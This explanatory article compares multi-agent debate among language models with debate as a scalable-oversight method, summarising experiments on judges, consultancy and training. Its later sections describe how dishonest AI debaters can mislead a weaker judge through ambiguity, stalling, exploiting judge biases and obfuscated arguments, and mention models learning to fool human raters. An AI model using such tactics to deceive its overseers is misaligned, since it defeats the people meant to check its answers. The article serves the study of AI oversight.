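# Multi-agent debate for accuracy and debate as oversight: two uses of arguing language models

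## Two procedures called debate

Researchers use the word "debate" for two procedures in which large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, argue with one another. In multi-agent debate, several models try to reach a more accurate answer to a question by reading one another's answers and revising their own over a few rounds. The final answer is the one they agree on or the one that wins a vote. In debate as oversight, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less or can do less than they can. This is meant to let the judge supervise models whose work the judge could not check alone.

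Debate as oversight came first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*, when language models were still too poor at conversation to try it in words. Five years later, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of ChatGPT discuss arithmetic, chess moves and biographies, and reported more accurate answers in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. One school problem from their work shows how much the two procedures differ.

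### Discussion among copies of a model

Multi-agent debate relies on a model's ability to give different answers to the same question. A model writes in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Two samples from the same model can therefore follow different reasoning and reach different answers. Each running copy of a model in the debate is called an agent.

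The problem is to find the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

Du and colleagues show two agents working on the problem. In the first round, Agent 1 treated the number of rubies as an unknown, tried some values, settled on 40 for no good reason and reported a total of 225. Agent 2 went through the quantities in order and reported 595. Each agent then received the other's full response and was told to use it as additional information and give an updated answer.

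In the second round, Agent 1 accepted that there were 140 rubies but kept part of its earlier misreading. It subtracted 35 again after doubling, which gave 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 emeralds and a total of 560. Agent 2 still answered 595. The discussion ended after one more exchange, with both agents answering 595.

Agent 1 gave three different answers in three rounds and paid nothing for it. Revision of this kind is what the procedure is for. The transcript is less clear about why the last revision happened. Agent 1's final message agrees with the 140 rubies and the total of 595 and never mentions emeralds, so it may have found its slip or it may simply have given way to the other agent. (When an agent drops its answer because others disagree, whatever the merit of their reasons, that is conformity.)

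The agents reached the answer themselves by agreeing on it, without an outside judge. When agents still disagree after the last round, a majority vote over their answers usually decides the result.

Majority vote is also a method in its own right. It takes the most frequent of several independent answers, with no discussion between agents. If five samples on the treasure chest came out as 595, 225, 595, 560 and 595, the vote would return 595. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named the single-model version self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that correct solutions reach the same answer even by different routes, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school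 mathematics problems.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes multi-agent debate as a process with *N* agents and *T* rounds. Every agent first answers the question independently. In each later round, every agent sees the question again, along with answers from the previous round, and answers again. A vote over the last set of answers decides the result, so debate with zero rounds is a plain majority vote.

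Voting is the natural baseline for multi-agent debate because it keeps the multiple agents but removes the discussion. Five agents that discuss for two rounds produce fifteen responses, five at the start and five in each round, while a vote among five agents uses five. An equal-compute comparison gives both methods the same number of model calls or tokens, so the vote here would use fifteen samples. Without that adjustment, a win for discussion might only reflect the extra computation.

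### Argument before a weaker judge

Debate as oversight responds to a problem in supervising models. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the highly rated kind of answer more common. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The supervisor can also be an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the field as the study of how less capable systems might oversee more capable ones, and lists debate among the techniques.

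Irving and colleagues set debate up as a game. Two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge, either a person or a model, reads the arguments and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so neither debater gains by letting the other's mistake pass.

The treasure-chest problem can also go through this procedure, as in the following invented example. Suppose the judge gets lost in word problems with several steps but can do a single multiplication. One debater, Alice, defends 595, and the other, Bob, defends 560.

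Alice opens by breaking the total into 175 diamonds, 140 rubies and 280 emeralds. Bob has to say which part is wrong. The question gives the number of diamonds, and Bob's own total also depends on 140 rubies, so Bob disputes the emeralds and puts them at 245. The two emerald counts differ by 35, which is the whole difference between the two totals. Alice then asks the judge whether twice 140 is 280 or 245. The judge doubles 140, gets 280, and rules for Alice.

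Alice and Bob, each trying to win, found the one step that decided the answer, so the judge didn't have to plan a solution or even add up the gems. Irving and colleagues describe the same narrowing for a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, where the debaters argue their way down to a single inference that a person with basic training could check. The chest example makes it look easier than it is to narrow a debate this neatly and to judge the last step correctly. Whether real debaters and judges can do so is a question for experiment.

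Suppose instead that Bob had noticed the slip halfway through and switched to 595. That switch was a success in the discussion between agents, but here it makes Alice the winner. Irving and colleagues say that a debater who switches arguments admits defeat. In their example about where to go on vacation, one debater proposes Alaska and the other counters with Bali. If the first debater then switches to Hawaii, the judge should rule for Bali, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The rule keeps debates short because the judge has to follow only one line of argument and can ignore any others the debaters might have raised.

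In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters more often assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, which guarantees a dispute and lets them score the judge against a known answer.

A judge can be weaker than the debaters because it is less informed or because it is less capable. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested less informed judges. The debaters had read a short story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the brief quotations they chose to reveal. In several of the tests in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a less capable model. The judge of the treasure chest is also weak in this second way. Kenton and colleagues took some of their questions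 from GSM8K, which Du and colleagues had used to test discussion among agents, so readers cannot tell from the type of problem which kind of debate an experiment is about.

### What the judge would have done otherwise

A judge who picks the right answer after a debate might have picked it without one. Experiments on debate as oversight therefore need comparison conditions, and two are standard.

In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the candidate answers, such as 595 and 560 for the treasure chest, and chooses without hearing any argument. If judges do as well this way as they do after a debate, the debate has not helped them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, make this comparison without a separate group of judges by asking each judge for an answer and a confidence level before and after the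 debate.

In consultancy, one model argues for one answer without an opponent. Michael and colleagues devised it to find out what the opponent in a debate contributes. Their consultant defended the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, and the judge could ask questions. They also doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge got as much argument per round as two debaters would supply. A consultant assigned 560 would mention the 245 emeralds confidently and in passing, and the judge would have to spot the problem unaided.

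The design imitates a bad case of training on human feedback, in which a rater hears from a single expert who may be misleading. The imitation is harsh because models in ordinary use are not deliberately wrong half the time, and Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. A clear win over direct answering would be stronger evidence for debate than a win over consultancy.

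### Answering a question and training a model

The two procedures are also used at different stages. Inference-time methods use more computation to answer a question, without changing the model. Training happens earlier and changes the model by rewarding some outputs so that it produces more like them.

Multi-agent debate is an inference-time method, so every new question needs a new debate. Anyone with access to a chatbot could run the procedure, because Du and colleagues needed only to send text to a model and read its replies.

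Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a training method. A model debates a copy of itself many times, and the judge's verdicts determine its rewards. They hoped that by learning to win, the model would learn to give answers that withstand an opponent's criticism. After training, the debates can stop, and a user who asked the model about the treasure chest would read only "595", with no Bob or judge involved.

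Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in this way on mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution and then, as critic, attacked it. A weaker model, which was not itself trained, gave eight separate verdicts each time. If six of the eight favored the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The two rewards always added up to one, so the players had the same incentives as in a zero-sum game. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the effects of the training, not to set the rewards.

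Many other experiments on debate as oversight involve no training. Researchers prompt existing models to take sides and check how often the judge decides correctly. Bowman and colleagues regard prompting as an approximation, since the full procedure needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used prompting in their 2024 experiments and present their results as a stand-in for what training might do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

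Du and colleagues suggest that the answers agents reach by discussion could be used to train the model that produced them. Multi-agent debate would then also be part of training, but it would still have no weaker judge.

### The two procedures side by side

| | Multi-agent debate | Debate as oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A more accurate answer | Supervision of models too capable to check directly |
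| Roles | Several agents, all trying to answer the question | Two debaters on opposing sides, and a judge |
| Who decides | The agents, by agreement or vote | The judge |
| Is the decider weaker? | No, the agents decide for themselves | Yes, in information or in capability |
| A participant changes its answer | Normal, and often the hoped-for result | The participant concedes and loses |
| When it runs | When someone asks a question | In training, by design; many experiments only prompt existing models |
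| What counts as success | The final answer is right more often | The judge decides correctly more often, and training on the verdicts makes the model more truthful |
| Right comparison | Majority vote at equal cost | Direct answering and consultancy |

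## The case for discussion among models as a route to better answers

Du and colleagues modeled multi-agent debate on two similar ways people check their work. A student who solves an exam problem by two different routes has good reason to trust the answer if the results match, and rechecks both solutions if they don't. Similarly, a person can check a biography against several sources.

### How the discussion runs

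The treasure-chest discussion followed the steps that Du and colleagues used for every task:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own and gives its reasoning.
2. A program pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. Each agent writes a new response.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the latest responses, for a set number of rounds.
5. The answer the agents share at the end becomes the final answer.

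With many agents, the pasted text grew too long for the model, so ChatGPT first summarized the responses. The summaries also gave better results than pasting the full responses.

The wording of the request in step 2 changed how quickly the agents agreed. Du and colleagues compared a "short" and a "long" prompt, named for the length of the debates they produced. The short prompt asked for an update "based off the opinion of other agents", and the agents agreed quickly. The long prompt told each agent to use the other opinions "as additional advice". Agents then kept their own solutions for longer, and the answers they agreed on were more often right. Even so, Du and colleagues found the agents rather agreeable, which they suspect is a result of training on human feedback.

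### The first results

These results come from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, which current models far outperform. Most tests used three agents, two rounds and 100 questions per task. In the arithmetic task, the agents evaluated expressions such as 12+15×21+0−3×27. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. The model also wrote short biographies of 524 computer scientists, which ChatGPT compared with facts from Wikipedia.

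| Accuracy in percent | Model calls per question | Arithmetic | School mathematics (GSM8K) | MMLU | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 | 66.0 |
| Majority vote of three agents | 3 | 69.0 | 81.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Debate among three agents | 6 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 | 73.8 |

The call counts in the table follow Du and colleagues, who count the independent answers as Round 1, so two rounds mean three answers and three revisions. The vote used only the three answers. The two methods therefore did not use equal compute. Debate made twice as many calls, and its revision calls were longer because each prompt contained the other agents' responses.

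Debate's lead over voting is uneven. It is almost 13 points in arithmetic but only four problems out of a hundred in school mathematics, where the reported margins are 3.9 points for the vote and 3.5 for the debate, so that result could easily be chance. Du and colleagues did not test voting on the factual tasks because free-form responses are hard to match up. That is true of biographies, but an MMLU answer is a single letter, so they could easily have taken a vote there.

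Du and colleagues did compare debate with self-reflection, in which a single agent criticizes its own answer and tries again. Reflection raised arithmetic accuracy to 72.1% but lowered school mathematics to 75.0% and MMLU to 57.7%. Proponents consider this contrast important because it suggests that an agent gets something from another agent's solution that it can't get by rereading its own. In debate, arithmetic accuracy also kept rising with more agents, and with more rounds up to the fourth.

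### Why reading other answers might help

One proposed mechanism is that debate reveals which facts the model is unsure of. Copies of the model tend to give different versions of such a fact, even though each reports high confidence in its own version when asked. Their disagreement therefore reveals uncertainty that they don't report. In the biography debates, agents tended to drop the details they disagreed about and keep the ones they shared. However, the biography score is weak evidence for this mechanism because it measures agreement with a list of known facts, so it would not detect an invented prize or degree that the list doesn't cover.

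Discussion can also produce a right answer that no agent had at the start. Du and colleagues give an example with ChatGPT and Bard, then Google's chatbot. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of the download, a forced restart takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download over. The answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. ChatGPT answered 120, because it counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart. Bard made a different mistake and answered 100, but its response mentioned that the whole file takes 100 minutes to download. After reading that response, ChatGPT used 100 minutes for the second download and answered 160.

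A majority vote could not have done this, because it can only return an answer that some agent has already given. Over 20 school problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two in discussion solved 17. The sample is tiny, but this is the clearest example of what discussion could add to voting.

The last mechanism concerns which answers change during discussion. When all the copies gave the same answer to a factual question, Du and colleagues found it very hard to persuade an agent to change it. When the copies differed, agents changed their answers readily and settled on a more accurate one. If that holds in general, discussion mostly changes answers that were uncertain to begin with. Du and colleagues suggest measuring a model's confidence by how easily it is persuaded. This would not show whether the answer is correct, because copies of a model can all be confident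 in the same mistake.

They were open about failures. Agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and then affirmed it confidently. One of their transcripts concerns an order for 400 toys. Four workers make 200 toys in a ten-hour shift, a fifth worker helps, and at the end 20 toys are still missing, so the fifth worker made 180, or 18 an hour. The two agents began with 22 and 2. In the next round they answered 7 and 18. In the last round both answered 3.6, having divided the correct 18 by five for no reason. The right answer was on the table and the discussion lost it. (How much of this is conformity is a separate question.)

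Du and colleagues also note that debate takes more computation than other ways of prompting a model, and that in long debates the agents attended mostly to the latest responses. The researchers expected better models to ease the second limitation.

### Assigned opponents

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) observed in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* that a model reviewing its own work tends to cling to its first answer, the opposite problem from agents agreeing too readily. They use the term "degeneration of thought" to mean that once the model is confident, further reflection brings no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong.

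Their remedy was to instruct one debater to disagree. An affirmative debater answers the question, and a negative debater disagrees, giving its own reasons and answer. After each round, a judge decides whether a correct solution has emerged. If so, the debate ends; otherwise it continues for up to three rounds, after which the judge must extract an answer from the whole exchange. In the main experiments, the judge was the same model as the debaters and saw the same question, so this is multi-agent debate rather than debate as oversight.

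A puzzle about rolling circles illustrates the hoped-for benefit of debate. It asks how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is four, because the ratio of the circumferences gives three turns and the trip around the large circle adds one. A model that reflected on its own answer of three only confirmed it. In the debate, the negative debater pointed out the extra turn, and the judge accepted four.

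On 200 questions with traps of this kind, gpt-3.5-turbo alone got 26.0% right. Self-reflection got 27.5%, self-consistency 29.5% and the debate 37.0%, well below GPT-4's 51.0%. The debate also improved translations of ambiguous Chinese sentences, such as one that, translated literally, has an army "eat up" an enemy division instead of destroying it. On sentences with an ambiguous word, human raters gave the debate's translations 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for the same model alone and 3.41 for GPT-4.

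Debaters told to disagree on every point did worse than debaters told that they need not fully agree because the aim was to find the correct answer. Adding a third and fourth debater made translations worse, as did forcing the debate to continue after the judge would have stopped it. With gpt-3.5-turbo in all three roles, the judge sided with the negative debater 104 times and the affirmative 87 times. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the negative debater was correcting mistakes in the first answer, though a judge with a slight bias toward the last speaker would produce the same pattern.

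Later researchers have found little benefit from the protocol on ordinary reasoning questions. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate*, tested it with GPT-4o-mini on competition mathematics, where it scored 62.4%, compared with 67.3% for one agent reasoning step by step. They conclude that it may suit translation better than reasoning. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reasoning Diverges*, tested it with ten newer open models on questions that take several linked facts to answer. For all ten models, its average score was lower than that of a single step-by-step answer.

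### Personas and mixed teams

Copies of one model share its training and therefore many of its mistakes. A simple formula from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, shows why this limits a group. They treat each response as a noisy estimate of the truth and write ρ for the correlation between any two responses. *N* responses are then worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or fewer than two. Even a thousand agents would not get past two. The formula describes the averaging of numbers, so it is only a rough guide to agents who read and rewrite arguments, but it explains why so many variants try to make the agents differ.

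The easiest way to make the copies differ is to give each one a different role. When Du and colleagues had their agents act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, accuracy on MMLU rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used personas to judge which of two chatbot replies is better, a task without a single correct solution. They wanted to replace the one-sided view of a single evaluator with a panel. The panel doesn't have to agree, because it votes, or averages its scores if the task calls for a number.

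On 80 questions, one ChatGPT evaluator matched the human verdict 53.8% of the time. Two evaluators with identical role descriptions matched it at the same rate, and two with different personas reached 60.0%. Discussion helped here only when the personas differed, and the gain was just five questions. For GPT-4, the improvement was smaller, from 61.3% to 63.8%. Longer discussions brought no clear further benefit.

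Liu, Cao and colleagues argue that personas don't change how agents think, so they vary the solution method instead. One agent reasons step by step, another first states the general principles involved, and a third writes a short computer program. With GPT-4o-mini, this team scored 71.1% on competition mathematics, compared with 70.6% for a debate in which all three agents reasoned step by step, a difference of four questions out of 700. With Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, a team of three agents that all wrote programs did slightly better than the varied team.

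The agents in a discussion can also run on different underlying models. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) used ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each agent gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence level. During the discussion, each agent saw the responses grouped by answer, along with a few human explanations that had corrected the other agents on earlier questions. A vote weighted by confidence decided the result.

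On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step common-sense reasoning, the mixed team scored 79.0%. Using three copies of ChatGPT in the same procedure lowered the score to 72.2%, a larger drop than Chen and colleagues saw from removing any other component. Plain debate among three copies of ChatGPT, in the style of Du and colleagues, scored 66.7%, no better than the 67.3% ChatGPT scored alone.

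Chen and colleagues also recorded the team's vote after every round, a rare measure of what discussion itself contributed. The vote was 74.3% accurate before any discussion, 77.0% after one round, 79.0% after two and 78.7% after three. Two rounds of discussion therefore added almost five points on a set of 100 questions. Part of the overall result depended on human explanations, without which the team scored 74.5%.

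### Debating only where it might matter

Another group of variants is based on the observation that discussion can make a good answer worse. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), agents classify how the statements in an argument relate to one another. Debating every case improved 249 classifications and worsened 236. Most changes were harmful when the first prediction had been confident, but debate clearly helped when it had been uncertain. Limiting debate to the least certain 14% of cases separated most of the benefit from the harm.

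*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to question answering. One agent answers first, and the program averages the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. If the average is above a threshold, the program keeps the answer. Otherwise, two more agents join for a debate. With GPT-4o-mini on a set of murder mysteries and similar puzzles, this method reached 57.4% accuracy with about two model calls per question. Debating every question reached 57.3% with six calls, and a single answer reached 55.8%.

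The threshold also affected whether changed answers got better or worse. When copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated every question, 60% of the changes between right and wrong went from right to wrong. With selective debate, the share was 13%. In a mixed team, however, the share was higher with selective debate (47%) than with debate on every question (31%), so selective debate does not always reduce the share of harmful changes.

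A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the ratings it uses, and Du and colleagues had already found that agents report high confidence in nearly everything. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) addresses this by training agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 in line with how often they are right, and to take the other agents' ratings into account.

*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has two different models answer a question and debate only if they disagree. The debate ends when they reach agreement or the program detects that they are swapping answers or repeating themselves. If it ends without agreement, additional agents vote, some after reading a summary of the debate and some without it. On MMLU the method scored 86.3%, compared with 83.9% for ordinary debate among copies of the stronger of its two models.

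Gao and colleagues limit what the agents debate rather than how often they debate. Their program splits each agent's reasoning into steps, finds the earliest step where the agents conflict, and has them discuss only the reasoning up to that point. Once the agents resolve the conflict, they continue from there. On each of the ten models, the program's average score was 1.3 to 6.5 points higher than the best rival method's.

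### What proponents claim now

Much of the argument still depends on the early results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the experiments of Du, Liang and Chan and their colleagues as successes, and Nguyen and colleagues treat "consistent gains over single agents" as already established. They add a filter that passes on only the responses that disagree most with one another and with the majority. On four small models, the filter improved on ordinary debate by 2 to 10 points, averaged over six benchmarks.

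*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) supports the claim that debate improves on a single agent. It tested 23 small models and found that debate added 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, although the advantage disappeared against a majority vote with the same budget. The gain is not consistent across models, however. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, ordinary debate had a higher average than a single step-by-step answer on only five of the ten models.

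*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful version of the case. It grants that debate often fails to beat a majority vote. For debate to do better, some agent has to propose the right answer, and the group has to recognize it even though most agents favor another. Suppose three agents answer the treasure-chest problem with 225, 225 and 595. A vote returns 225, even though one agent found the correct total, 595. Zhao and colleagues call the share of such cases recoverable headroom. They choose teams whose members tend to supply correct answers that the others miss, and they give the agents evidence for and against each proposal before the final answer.

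With two underlying models and equal budgets, they report that these teams are more accurate, and that interaction improves accuracy beyond what the same final step achieves on the initial answers alone. This claim is narrower than the one Du and colleagues made in 2023. It covers cases where the majority overlooked a right answer, but not cases like Carla's download, where no agent was right at first.

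## The case for adversarial debate as a way to supervise stronger models

The researchers discussed in the previous section could measure accuracy because they had something to score answers against, usually a list of correct answers. Irving and colleagues were concerned with questions that have no such list, and whose right answers people can't recognize even when a model gives them.

### When ratings stop working

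Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how much people can help a model learn them. People can label photographs, so a model can learn that task by imitation. They can't control a simulated robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but they can see whether it landed one, so a model can learn from their ratings. On the hardest tasks, people can neither do the work nor judge it, because the flaw in an answer may be too subtle for them to find.

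When raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, their ratings reward answers that merely look right. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, compare this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. They also mention a program in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong movement because its raters saw only a flat video clip, in which the movement looked right.

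A second model could point out flaws that the rater missed, but its criticism may also be mistaken in a way the rater can't detect, and so may the reply to it. Irving and colleagues propose letting the exchange continue until it reaches something a person can decide. They compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess program, is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero answers the move and the two play to the end, the amateur only has to count the score.

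### The game and its central claim

In the debate game, two debaters state their answers and argue in short turns, and only one can win. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing".

The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An informal version with human players shows why this might be so. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat that the judge cannot see. The honest debater says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The other, who has to defend "dog", says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue above and below the spot. Each lie has to fit the rest of the picture, and eventually the liar cannot find one that does. The honest debater can then reveal a single pixel to settle the dispute. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult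 to lie in this game, but they say experiments are needed to determine whether the claim holds for other questions and judges.

If the claim holds, they hope three things will follow. The first is that in equilibrium, when neither debater can do better by changing its strategy, both should tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

They also hope that training can get close to such a state and stay there. Programs have mastered Go by playing against themselves, which is encouraging. But debaters might instead cycle between honesty and lying. After becoming honest, they could lose their skill at exposing lies, which would let one of them go back to lying and win for a while.

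A final hope is that the trained debaters will be about as capable as models trained without any safety measures. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to avoid the method.

### Counting primes with a judge who can check only one number

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 1,048,576, or 2<sup>20</sup>. The answer is 82,025. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a million.

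Alice wants to convince the judge that the total is 82,026. The rules require Alice to say how many of these primes lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, which add up to 82,025, so at least one of Alice's counts must be wrong. Say Alice gives the correct count for the lower half and 38,636 for the upper half. Bob points out that the count for the upper half is wrong. Alice must then split that half in two and give a count for each part, and again at least one count must be wrong.

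After 20 halvings, only one number is left, and Alice is committed to a false statement about it. If Alice put the extra prime in the upper half every time, that number is 1,048,575, which ends in 5 and so is not prime. The judge checks it and rules for Bob. Until then, the judge only had to confirm that the counts added up.

If Alice had given the true total, Bob would have had no winning reply, because she could have supported it with true counts at every halving. Doubling the range adds only one more halving.

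Irving and colleagues generalize the example with a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with moderate memory, however long it takes. If both debaters play optimally, a judge with moderate time can settle any problem in PSPACE, whereas a judge checking a single model's answer is limited to the class NP, which is probably much smaller. They call the theorem an analogy because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

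Disputes about practical work could narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one debater submits a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value. The first debater traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the company runs.

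### Why the debaters don't simply confer

Alice and Bob, the two debaters, are each rewarded only for winning the judge's decision, so they can't both gain from reaching agreement, as agents in a group discussion can.

The rule that switching answers means losing keeps debates short and also stops debaters from moving a lie once it is challenged. Suppose Alice could revise earlier counts in the prime-counting debate. Once Bob had picked the upper half, Alice could correct that count and move the extra prime to the lower half, which the debate had already left behind. No number of halvings would then expose the lie.

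Training may take more debates than people have time to judge. Irving and colleagues therefore propose training another model to predict human verdicts, which they expect can be less capable than the debaters because judging should be easier than debating. After training, their debaters can answer users without debating. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) instead keep a second model available when the first answers real questions. Users trust the answer unless the second model points out a flaw, and no human judge takes part.

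### The first experiment

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to name a digit from six inked pixels chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time.

In the debate, two debaters saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. The judge decided which digit fitted the six pixels better. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. When the judge saw four pixels instead of six, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

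Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, but the comparison is fairer than that difference suggests because the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. In another version, the liar didn't name a digit in advance and won if the judge preferred any wrong one. With six pixels, the honest debater then won 74.4% of the time, about 14 points less than when the liar had to commit.

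The experiment shows that having opponents choose the evidence can help a judge who sees very little of it, and that the honest debater had the advantage in this game. But it tests only an information gap. The judge had no argument to follow, and the debaters couldn't make false statements about the evidence. The debaters also weren't trained; a search program chose their moves by trying thousands of continuations against the judge.

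Most of the successful lies involved the same few digits, such as a 5 passed off as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater couldn't point to the blank space where an 8 would have had ink.

### Persuasive falsehoods

One objection to debate is that rewarding models for convincing people could train them to deceive. Irving and colleagues reply that models trained by other methods can also learn to fool whoever rewards them, and that debate at least provides an opponent who is rewarded for exposing the deception. Julian Michael, who worked on the 2023 experiments with human judges, gives much the same reply in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, and adds that judges could reject arguments from a debater who is clearly arguing in bad faith.

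The reply depends on judges who can recognize a falsehood once a debater exposes it. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, choosing people who are good at judging, training them, or at least finding out which questions people can't judge. The problem remains open. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK government's AI Security Institute has found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

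Even an unbiased judge can reach the wrong answer if the debate is too short. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a model in which each argument reveals one true fact. The judge reasons correctly from the facts revealed but hears only *N* arguments from each side. If the answer depends on *N* facts or fewer, the truth wins, because the honest debater can reveal them all without help. If it depends on even one more, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

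They describe several ways an honest debater can lose. To prove that every part of a machine works, for instance, the honest debater must go through them all, while the liar only has to avoid mentioning them. On other questions, each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, so the last speaker wins. A liar can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that the honest debater must spend a turn explaining away.

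The first of these failures arises partly because the model does not allow general claims. In the prime-counting debate, Alice could make a claim about half a million numbers at once and leave Bob to find the error. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably critical to making debate work. They also suggest that if reversing the speaking order greatly affects who wins, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

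### Arguments too tangled to refute

The most persistent objection to debate came from experiments with people. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI held debates about tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters got away with dodging questions, pretending not to understand them and changing the subject, so the team required debaters to split their arguments into short claims and spend each round on one disputed claim.

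Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. Suppose Alice says there are five primes up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four, and she has counted 5 twice. But whichever half Bob disputes, Alice can say she meant "between" to include 5. The remedy was cross-examination, in which Bob questions a copy of Alice saved from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which half Bob will dispute, so it can't tailor its definition. If its answer conflicts with what Alice says later, Bob can quote it to the judge.

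The team found no remedy for the next problem, which Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* calls obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that such an argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it. The simplest example in the paper concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. Bob shows with a standard test that the number is not prime. Alice insists that it is, picks some number *X*, and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above. One of Alice's claims must be false, but Bob can't say which without knowing where the factors are. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could identify the false half by counting the primes in it. Here Bob has no way to identify the false claim, and a debater who can't point to a flaw loses.

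Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, since the judge might realize that finding factors is much harder than running Bob's test. In the physics debates, however, they could construct an obfuscated argument that looked just like an honest one for every question they had been studying. The debater supported a false answer with a claim that would be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true otherwise, then supported that claim in the same way, and so on. After enough steps, the debater was either defending something true or had collected enough false claims to support almost any conclusion.

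The original hope was that debaters could show that an enormous argument was sound by examining a small part of it. Barnes and Christiano now call that "overly optimistic". They think debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't matter.

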